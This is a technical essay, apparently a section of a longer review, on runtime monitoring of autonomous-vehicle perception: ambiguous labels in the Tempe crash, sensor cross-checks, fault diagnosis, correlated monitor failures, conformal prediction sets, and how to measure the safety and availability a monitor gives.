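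With a threshold of two changes in two seconds, such a monitor would have raised an alarm in Tempe 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits. A monitor that ignored the label "other" and reacted to the first change between known classes would not have raised an alarm until the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, when the remaining 48 metres or so were barely enough to stop.

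A good rule is easy to choose with hindsight, but a rule that gives early alarms would also give frequent ones. About 2% of tracked objects changed class in the Lyft data from 2021, so a car that passes 50 objects a minute would encounter roughly one such object every minute. Requiring two changes would reduce alarms, but braking hard for each remaining one would still be dangerous. Uber's one-second delay is one way engineers may respond to that problem.

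An ambiguous object can also keep a steady label. If a network gives the person behind the parked car 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 for "rider" in every frame, the label never changes. The stop sign on the billboard is labeled "stop sign" for as long as it is in view. The monitor detects ambiguity only if the probabilities are close and the frames differ enough to change which label is most probable.

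Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour a more ambitious use of time, in which the car would predict the next sensor readings from its current model of the surroundings and adjust the model to keep the prediction error small. A large error would trigger slower reasoning about what might explain it. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the readings, the slower process might add to the model a hypothetical white truck hiding it, and the car could change lanes as a precaution. This would give the planner a second interpretation, but they propose it as an architecture and report no experiment.

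### Comparing camera and lidar

According to the NTSB's table, the first label in Tempe came from radar and every later one from lidar, so most of the switching happened within the classification of lidar data. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the changing labels partly to the way Uber's software combined its sensors, preferring first one and then another, but the table doesn't support this for most of the sequence. In the car's forward camera recording, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Comparing camera and lidar data might therefore have raised an early alarm about an object that only one sensor had detected, but the camera could not have helped label it until very late.

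Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares two lists of objects, one from a camera and one from a lidar sensor. Each entry includes the object's class, width, height and distance, and the time of the measurement. The monitor works as follows:

1. It calculates a safety zone around the car from values such as its speed and steering angle, and ignores objects outside it.
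2. If both lists are then empty, it reports that they are consistent.
3. Otherwise it pairs objects whose class, size and distance differ by less than set thresholds.
4. If an object still has no partner after a time limit, it reports an inconsistency. The time limit is necessary because the two sensors deliver data at different rates.

The monitor was tested on a stationary, one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. When only the lidar could detect a wooden dummy, the monitor reported an inconsistency if the dummy was inside the safety zone and none if it was outside. When both sensors detected a traffic light, it reported consistency. These results show that the monitor works as designed, but they don't provide a rate of missed problems or false alarms, and nothing in the scenes moved. The camera and lidar object lists also came from the same type of small neural network, so the two sources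 were less different than the use of two sensors suggests.

This monitor would raise an alarm if the camera's network called the person with the bicycle a pedestrian and the lidar's network called them a rider. If both chose "pedestrian" by a narrow margin, it would report agreement. It would also raise no alarm for an object that both networks miss, because of the second step.

By June 2025, developers had adopted better ways of combining sensors than Uber's. But according to Bloomfield and Rushby's report, revised that month, it was still not known how to provide assurance for how these methods behave.

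### Inferring which module is wrong

When two sensors disagree, that alone doesn't show which one to trust. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) addresses this problem with a method that computer scientists have studied since the 1960s for finding faulty processors. In the paper's example, five modules form a ring and each one checks the next. A working module always reports correctly, while a faulty one may report anything.

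Suppose only module 1 is faulty. Module 5 reports a fault in module 1, and modules 2, 3 and 4 report no faults. If module 5 were the faulty one, module 4 would have reported it, so the fault must be in module 1. With two faults, the reports may not identify the faulty modules. Suppose module 5 reports a fault in module 1 and module 2 reports a fault in module 3. Modules 1 and 3 may both be faulty, or modules 1 and 2 may be, in which case module 2's report is wrong. In general, identifying t faults for certain requires at least 2t + 1 modules. Comparing a camera with a lidar sensor can reveal a fault, but identifying which of them has failed requires at least a third source.

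In Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, this idea becomes a diagnostic graph, which links every possible fault to the tests that might reveal it. The team applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo has separate camera, lidar and radar detectors and a fourth module that combines their results. For each of the six pairs of outputs, the monitor ran three tests:

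- whether both outputs contain the same number of objects
- whether the positions of matched objects differ by less than 2.5 metres
- whether matched objects have the same class

The 18 tests ran every 0.3 seconds in ten difficult scenarios, under varying light and weather. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck, and in another an overturned truck blocked the lane. The simulator supplied the correct answers. The team used 1,320 samples to train its methods and 165 to test them.

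The best overall method was a factor graph, a probabilistic model that finds the most likely set of faults given all the test results. The team compared it with two simple rules. The first labels every component involved in a failed test as faulty, while the second labels only the component that engineers consider less reliable, with radar ranked most reliable and the camera least.

| Method | Accuracy, all faults identified | Accuracy, faults in outputs | Accuracy, faults in modules | Accuracy, detecting whether any fault exists |
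|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less reliable component | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blame every component in the test | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was less than one percentage point better overall than a fixed ranking of the components. It was worse at detecting whether anything was wrong, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues recommend a simple rule for that task instead. The method's recall was lower than its accuracy, at 67%, so it missed about a third of the faults. Linking the results from two successive moments raised overall accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%.

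The test for matching classes is the most relevant to ambiguity, since it would react if the camera and lidar detectors assigned different labels to the person with the bicycle. But the published accuracies combine class errors with missed and misplaced objects. The simulator also gives every object one true class, so the experiment can't show what the monitor does when two labels are defensible.

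Another scenario shows the method's benefit and its main weakness. A deer crosses the road, and the radar detects it but the camera does not. The monitor correctly identifies the camera as the source of the error and raises an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needs only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer leaves the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar detectors both miss it, so their outputs agree and the alarm stops until the radar detects the deer again. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

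### When every component fails together

The comparison missed the deer because two detectors made the same mistake. Antonante and colleagues calculated how much such mistakes weaken the guarantees for Apollo. If a test fails whenever any of its components is faulty, the graph can identify up to five simultaneous faults with certainty. That number drops to three if a test may pass when all its components are faulty, and there is no guarantee if a test may pass when even one is faulty.

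Their formula for unreliable tests also deals poorly with shared mistakes. It multiplies a separate factor for each component:

P(pass) = Π (1 − p_d) over the faulty components × Π (1 − p_a) over the working ones

Here p_d is the probability that the test detects a fault and p_a is the probability of a false alarm. With p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.05, two working detectors pass with probability 0.90, a working and a faulty one with probability 0.095, and two faulty ones with probability 0.01. But if both detectors miss the same deer and nothing else is wrong, they will always pass a test that counts objects.

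The same assumption of independence can make a second monitor look more valuable than it is. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 in 100 problem cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 1 in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). If some cases are so hard that both monitors always miss them, and the monitors fail independently on the rest, both miss the same case more often than that, even though each still misses 1 in 100 overall.

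| Share of cases too hard for both | Cases missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 198 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,081 |
| 1 in 200 | 5,025 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

If only 1 case in 1,000 is too hard for both monitors, the number of cases they both miss is almost eleven times what multiplying their miss rates predicts. In the last row, the second monitor catches no cases that the first misses.

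Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody should assume independence, because some circumstances are "just plain hard to interpret" and may defeat every component at once. They cite the pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included this case. They also expect that collecting more data will not exhaust such cases, since the rare ones seem to form a long tail.

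Testing can't easily settle whether two monitors fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that they jointly miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 problem cases, engineers would need about 30,000 such cases without a single joint miss. For 1 in 100 million, the figure that Bloomfield and Rushby use to illustrate the multiplication argument, they would need about 300 million. Testing can still provide modest confidence in independence or reveal signs that it doesn't hold.

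Ambiguous inputs are likely to cause shared failures. Networks in an ensemble trained on the same labels will probably favor the same interpretation when an image lacks the detail needed to settle it. Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks often agreed on photographs that divided human raters, so agreement between models is weak evidence that an input is clear.

A second perception system can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, and object only to claims about how much more. They suggest giving the second system an easier task, such as detecting an object without classifying it. Such a system would not have needed to choose between "vehicle" and "bicycle" in Tempe.

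### What another sensor or another second can settle

Whether sensors fail together depends on the source of the ambiguity. When a van has an advertisement with life-size cyclists on its back, a camera records much the same pattern of light as it would from real cyclists, but lidar shows that the figures lie on one flat surface. The ambiguity is specific to cameras, so adding a second camera with a different network would be much less useful than adding lidar.

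Lidar could help distinguish a stop sign printed on a billboard from a real one. Both are flat, but the printed sign is part of a larger panel, while a real sign usually has empty space around its edge. A lidar detector that only reports "flat object" would miss this difference, so engineers would have to design the comparison to check for it.

Adding a different kind of sensor doesn't help if the same obstacle blocks both sensors. A parked car that hides someone's legs from the camera will usually also hide them from a lidar sensor on the same roof. The table compares five cases, with judgements based on the geometry of each scene rather than on an experiment.

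| Case | Adding lidar to the camera | Observing for another second |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists printed on a van | Shows that the figures are flat | May help, as the figures never move relative to the van |
| Legs hidden by a parked car | Little help | Settles it if the view changes enough to reveal the legs |
| Indistinct figure far away | May confirm a solid object of human size | Often helps, as the car gets closer |
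| Cyclist waiting with one foot down | Little help, as the labelling rule is the problem | Little help until the cyclist moves |
| Stop sign leaning against a fence | Confirms a real sign, but not whether it applies | Little help unless other roadworks come into view |

A second of waiting costs a car 14 metres at 50 km/h and 20 metres at the speed of the car in Tempe. It is worth the distance only if the new frames contain new information. Software that combines frames carelessly can even make a persistent ambiguity disappear from its output. Suppose each frame of the person behind the parked car favours "pedestrian" over "rider" by 0.55 to 0.45. If the software treats ten frames as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds:

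(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4

That gives "pedestrian" a probability of 88% after one second at ten frames per second, and 98% after two. If the legs remain hidden, all the frames contain the same evidence and the probability should still be 55%. A monitor that measures the entropy of the combined prediction would stop raising alarms even though the extra frames added no information about the person.

Observing an object for longer can also show where it is going, which is what matters for driving, even if the system still cannot classify it. In Tempe, the system did not classify the woman correctly in five seconds of observation, but her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road.

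## Acting on several possible interpretations, and measuring whether a monitor helps

The car in Tempe could have slowed down without identifying the object, because the object was approaching the car's lane whatever its label. In other situations the right action depends on the label, so the planner needs to account for every label that is still possible. A prediction set is a list of those labels. Conformal prediction builds these sets with an error rate that engineers choose in advance.

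### How to build a prediction set

The method needs a trained classifier and some labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on, called calibration inputs. Suppose engineers have 99 of them and accept an error rate α of 10%. They take three steps:

1. For each calibration input, they compute a score of one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means that the classifier considered the true label unlikely.
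2. They sort the scores and pick the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.65.
3. For each new input, they keep every label whose score would be at most 0.65, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

If the classifier outputs 0.52 for "pedestrian", 0.45 for "rider" and 0.03 for "other", the prediction set is {pedestrian, rider}. If it outputs 0.90 for "pedestrian", the set contains only that label.

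The guarantee assumes only that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new input with any calibration input would not change their joint probability distribution. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, which reaches the same coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) by returning larger sets.

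In this example, an input with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets an empty set, although it is almost as ambiguous as possible. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm for empty sets as well as for sets with several labels.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) gives the distribution of coverage across those sets. Its standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 calibration inputs and 0.3 points with 9,999, so an unlucky set of 99 could leave the real coverage near 85%.

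### What an average of 90% can hide

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 inputs are ambiguous. In the extreme case, the sets could miss the true label for all 100 and still reach 90% coverage overall by containing it for 9,000 of the 9,900 clear inputs. Engineers who checked only overall coverage would not detect the failure on ambiguous inputs.

A less extreme failure is more likely. If an overconfident classifier assigns "person" a probability of 0.95 for the picture with the hidden legs, the prediction set contains only "person", which is wrong the 40% of the time that the person is riding. Conformal prediction sets the threshold but doesn't correct how the classifier divides probability between labels.

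One remedy is a separate threshold for each group of inputs. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes using one threshold per label, which guarantees coverage for rare labels as well as common ones. A threshold for ambiguous inputs is harder to apply, because the monitor would first have to recognise that an input is ambiguous. Calibration would also take more data. If 1% of inputs are ambiguous, engineers need about 9,900 random inputs to find 99 ambiguous ones. According to a proof the paper cites, finite data can't provide a useful guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions.

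### Calibration labels that people dispute

The calibration inputs need true labels, but the recorded label for an ambiguous image is often just the majority vote. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, showed that this weakens the guarantee, which then holds only for majority labels. If 60% of annotators call a picture "person" and 40% call it "rider", a set that contains only "person" counts as correct during calibration, even though it leaves out "rider".

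The team measured the effect using skin conditions, on which dermatologists often disagree. They calibrated the sets on majority labels to reach 72% coverage. Against the experts' own annotations, coverage fell short of that target by 10 percentage points on average.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws the calibration labels at random in proportion to the votes. The picture above gets the label "rider" in 40% of draws. Those draws produce high scores if the classifier favours "person", which raises the threshold and lets more labels into the sets. With one draw per input, the usual guarantee of 1 − α applies. Several draws per input make better use of the votes, but repeated copies of the same input are not exchangeable with a new one, so the proven guarantee drops to 1 − 2α, or 80% in the example. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) notes that coverage in practice is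 often close to 1 − α, and *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) recovers the full guarantee with a different statistic.

Even then, the guarantee concerns what experts would say about the image. Stutz and colleagues consider this the best anyone can hope for, because nobody observes labels from the true distribution. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) has since applied the method to ambiguous galaxies. No test on road images appears to have been published, although the votes Penquitt and colleagues collected for KITTI and Cityscapes would allow one.

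Majority labels also distort a network's probabilities. Engineers often correct an overconfident network by temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested this method on artificial data with one ambiguous cluster, whose points had a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another. Fitting T to majority labels reduced the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels. But the error rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true probabilities, because the fitted T of 0.62 made the network more confident.

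The same thing happened to a lesser degree with the CIFAR-10H photographs, where majority labels gave T = 2.03 and the annotators' votes gave T = 3.18. Tao and colleagues found that the correction worked as well with one randomly chosen annotation per picture as with the full distribution of votes.

### Conformal monitoring of planned paths

Marques and colleagues used conformal prediction to check a car's planned path instead of its object labels. Their monitor draws the path onto the front camera image and queries a vision-language model about whether following it would be safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision. The prediction set can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever it contains "unsafe".

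The team computed the scores from the probabilities of a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal state just before it answers, rather than from the model's own answer. They also "localized" the method by giving calibration images that produce a similar internal state to the new image more weight in setting the threshold, because some scenes are harder to judge than others. They corrected the threshold separately for "safe" and "unsafe".

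The study tested two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, on 15,321 frames from the CARLA simulator. The target was to flag 90% of the 2,489 frames that showed unsafe paths.

| Method | Unsafe paths flagged, Qwen | False alarms, Qwen | Unsafe paths flagged, Cosmos | False alarms, Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Full method with one correction for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
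| Full method without localization | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full method came close to its target, but it raised a false alarm on about half of the safe paths. With Qwen, only about one alarm in four was for an unsafe path. However, 37.6% of all frames got a set with both labels, so roughly two thirds of the alarms were for uncertain cases rather than definite verdicts of "unsafe". Marques and colleagues suggest responding differently to sets with both labels. The car might slow down for those and brake hard only for {unsafe}.

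The coverage is also not strictly guaranteed, because the frames were not exchangeable. Successive video frames resemble each other, and the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios. The monitor would not resolve the stop sign on the billboard either, because stopping for it needlessly might not cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. The team suggests extending the monitor to traffic-rule violations as a possible next step, but warns that reliable labels for them are hard to obtain.

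One way to deal with similar frames is to treat a whole drive as a single calibration example. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, using Waymo driving recordings that they redrew as small bird's-eye images. Their monitor estimates quantities such as the clearance ahead, subtracts a margin for error, and certifies a moment as safe only if the result is above zero.

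The stronger a monitor's guarantee, the fewer safe moments it can certify. One rule required enough clearance ahead and on both sides for a lane change, and it held practically all the time in the test data. The better of two monitors certified 77% of moments when the guarantee covered one randomly chosen moment per drive, but 33% when it covered every moment of the drive at once. A car that changed lanes only with the stronger certificate would have to wait in two thirds of the moments when changing was safe.

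### When an interpretation should change the action

Suppose a collision costs 1,000 units and a needless stop costs 1. Let p be the probability that the car will hit someone unless it brakes, and assume that braking always prevents the collision. Driving on has an expected cost of 1,000p, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Braking is cheaper if

p > 1 / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001

On a motorway, a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. If we assign such a stop a loss of 200, the threshold becomes 200 / 1,200, or about 0.17. A 5% chance that the figure ahead is a real person therefore justifies braking on a quiet street, but not an emergency stop on the motorway.

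Both thresholds are far from 50%, where entropy is highest. A prediction of 0.98 for "shadow" and 0.02 for "person" has too little entropy to trigger a typical alarm, but at the first set of costs the car should brake. A prediction set with 90% coverage has the same weakness. The one in the example dropped every label with a probability below 0.35. Engineers could lower the error rate to 0.1%, but the sets would be much larger and the method would need at least 999 calibration inputs. With fewer, it has to keep every label every time.

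A car usually has more than two options. Suppose slowing down on the motorway costs 10 and prevents 90% of collisions, so its expected cost is 10 + 100p. At p = 0.05, driving on costs 50, stopping costs 190 and slowing down costs 15. With these invented numbers, slowing down is best for any p between about 0.01 and 0.63. Slowing down also gives the sensors time to collect more evidence, as the shared stretch of the recovery paths did for the drone in Sinha and colleagues' work.

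The planner can ignore ambiguity unless the live interpretations, those likely enough to matter given the consequences of a mistake, call for different actions. Bickford Smith and colleagues' proposal to measure uncertainty by expected loss leads to the same conclusion. If a person is already in the lane, the car has to brake whether they are a pedestrian or a rider. The distinction matters if the person is at the edge of the road, where a rider would probably continue along the lane and a pedestrian might step into it. Ambiguity also matters when a stop sign may be in force or may be a picture, because the two interpretations call for opposite actions.

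### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A planner without reliable probabilities can prepare for the worst case among the possible interpretations. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested this for a simulated car that follows another vehicle and stays in its lane. The car's perception system estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the heading. Rain or fog can make these estimates badly wrong.

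The team collected about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states in varied weather. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, to infer which true states could have produced a given perceived state. During the drive, the system queries this network repeatedly to get a set of possible states. It picks the riskiest one, for instance the one with the shortest distance to the vehicle ahead, and the controller acts as if that state were true.

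Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

The evaluation covered 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without the correction, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with bad weather, but in none of the others. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe. These drives took only 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not have to go much slower to stay safe. In the 12 remaining failures, the set did not include the true state at some point. Nine of the 12 involved the same controller, and another controller had no failures at all, so the benefit also depends on how the controller uses the corrected state.

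On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. As with conformal prediction, the car was still unprotected in some scenarios despite the high average.

These errors came from bad weather, and the method would need changes before it could handle ambiguous labels. Distances have a natural order of risk, since a vehicle at 10 metres is more dangerous than one at 20, but interpretations often have no such order. If a truck on the motorway carries traffic lights, acting on the interpretation "working red light" would make the car stop in flowing traffic, which is the error the monitor was supposed to prevent. Yet this interpretation might seem the riskier one, because ignoring a real red light is dangerous.

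### Asking a person

A system may be able to refer ambiguous inputs to a person. *MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example in an underground mine, where fixed cameras watch for violations of 35 safety rules. A small vision-language model assigns a probability to each rule and to "no violation". If the entropy of these probabilities is below 0.001, a person receives only the most likely answer to confirm. Otherwise, an expert receives the three most likely answers. The threshold is very strict, requiring the model to assign a probability of roughly 99.99% to its top answer.

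In a test with 862 events, the team reports that the first route resolved 602 correctly and expert review recovered another 247, leaving 13 errors. But the model's top answer was correct for exactly 602 events in total, so either every correct answer fell below the strict threshold or the 602 include some that did not. The 247 also seem to be cases in which the correct answer was among the three candidates, and a real expert might not always choose it.

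The system then ran for four months on ten cameras. Of 96 confirmed violations, the system alone found 64, the inspectors alone found 7, and both found the other 25. The system operated around the clock, while the inspectors covered 18 hours a day, so part of the difference came from its longer hours.

Referral works in the mine because a minute's delay does no serious harm and a person confirms every finding before the system records it. A delivery robot on a pavement might be able to stop and wait for an answer. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, and the operator in Tempe was not watching the road shortly before the crash.

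A human reviewer could also settle the billboard case but not the hidden-legs case, because the image of the hidden legs doesn't contain the answer. The mine system made many of its errors in poor light, at long distances or when something blocked the view, and some of those images may have been unclear to the experts too.

### Counting errors caught instead of unfamiliar inputs found

Most studies of OOD detectors measure how well they separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong test because a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions. They propose measuring how many of the model's errors a monitor catches and how many correct predictions it rejects. They call detecting the model's errors out-of-model-scope detection, a term Dario and colleagues later used in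 their classification of monitors.

They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. As they brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. If the images at 80% count as out-of-distribution (OOD), a perfect OOD detector rejects four correct predictions for every error it stops. Checking whether a prediction matches its label is much easier than deciding which images are OOD.

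The team then asked how safe a system would be with an OOD detector that never makes a mistake. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from which dataset. They combined each of three ordinary image collections with nine sets of problem images: three with unknown classes, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. Running each combination on two networks gave 54 tests.

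Even with unknown classes, the easiest case for an OOD detector, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed more in tests with changed or attacked images. All the missed errors were on ordinary test images, which the detector accepts by definition.

The size of this gap depends on how many unfamiliar images the testers include. Suppose a network makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images and is wrong on every unknown object. A perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors if the test adds 10,000 unknown objects, but only 14% if it adds 100. On most roads, the proportion of unknown objects is probably closer to that in the smaller test, so benchmarks with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images make OOD detectors look more useful than they would be in a car.

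Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 tests, and the monitors ranked differently under the two ways of measuring. For example, a monitor called Outside-the-Box, which accepts only inputs whose features fall within the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. When the team left the training images that the network had misclassified out of a simple version of this monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% without a noticeable loss of precision. The experiments date from 2022 and used small photographs, and there appears to be no later version that includes a set of ambiguous images.

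#### An ambiguous input with a lucky label

Counting errors rewards a monitor for catching a wrong answer on a familiar picture, but it still relies on every input having one correct answer. The earlier example had 100 pictures of people with hidden legs, 60 standing and 40 riding. This measure counts 60 of the 100 alarms as false only because the network's answer, "person", happens to match the label.

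One solution is to weigh mistakes by their consequences. Suppose that acting on a wrong label incurs a loss of 20, while slowing down needlessly incurs a loss of 1. A monitor that raises an alarm for all 100 pictures causes 60 needless slowdowns, for a total loss of 60. Without alarms, the 40 errors produce a loss of 800. All 100 alarms were therefore sensible when the monitor raised them. Testers who have annotators' votes could compute the expected losses for each picture, and could report the results for ambiguous pictures separately so that the many clear ones don't dominate the results.

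### Safety gained and availability lost

A monitor has to improve safety without reducing availability, the system's ability to keep working, too much. If it rejected every prediction, it would prevent every perception error, but the car would never move. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) measures both safety and availability. Safety gain is the share of frames with an error that the monitor catches, residual hazard is the share with an error that it misses, and availability cost is the share on which it raises a false alarm.

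Their own monitor learns readable rules about when perception is unreliable, based on the weather, the type of street, the time of day and the image quality. It uses fuzzy logic, so a frame can partly match a rule. One rule, paraphrased, is that the object detector is unreliable on city streets on clear nights when the image is dark and has little contrast. The team tested the monitor on images from BDD100K, a dataset of real driving, and compared it with standard classifiers and with random alarms. The table counts only errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

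| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the dangerous errors but also rejected three quarters of the frames on which nothing dangerous had happened. The fuzzy rules rarely disturbed the car, but they caught no dangerous errors. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract a greater increase in safety than other monitors achieved. They explain the fuzzy rules' result by noting that they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector is unreliable, which left little to gain.

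The numbers are also too small to rank the monitors. The test had roughly 2,300 frames, so 0.5% is about eleven frames. Safety gain and residual hazard together cover all the dangerous errors in the test, so they should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The table still illustrates the trade-off well and shows why neither safety nor availability means much without the other.

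When the team counted every missed object, dangerous or not, about 55% of the fuzzy monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 46% of random alarms. Conditions such as weather and lighting are apparently poor predictors of whether the detector will miss something in a given frame. They are even worse predictors of ambiguity, which also occurs in good light and clear weather.

This also limits a common way of documenting that a system is safe, which is to list the conditions in which it may operate. Salvi and colleagues followed ISO 34503, a standard for describing these conditions for automated vehicles, to turn their rules into a list of permitted weather, streets and times of day. Most ambiguous inputs occur within the permitted conditions, so a monitor that checks the list will not react to them.

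The team then estimated how often perception might cause a crash within the permitted conditions. They multiplied the rate of dangerous misses per frame (0.23) by the share of frames with a stopped car ahead (0.0022) and by the chance that a miss leads to a crash, which they set to 1. The result, about 0.0005 per frame, would mean a crash every three minutes or so at ten frames per second. It is so high because the last factor is extremely cautious, since a crash in their scenario takes 14 missed detections in a row. An engineer could add ambiguous inputs to the same kind of calculation, but would need to know how often they occur and how often the car then does the wrong thing. Neither figure is well established for road scenes.

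### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1% of inputs are ambiguous, and a monitor detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That would be a good result in most of the experiments above. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are ambiguous and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are for inputs that are actually ambiguous.

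Even if the monitor caught all 100 ambiguous inputs, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 17%. To make half of the alarms correct, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. If one in ten ambiguous inputs calls for a different action, only 9 of the 585 alarms identify such an input.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on how the car responds to an alarm. Even if every ambiguous input would otherwise end in a collision, a 15% chance falls just short of the 17% needed to justify stopping on the motorway, given the figures above, but is far more than the 0.1% needed to justify braking on an empty street. The same monitor could therefore be worth having in a car that slows down after an alarm but dangerous in one that makes an emergency stop.
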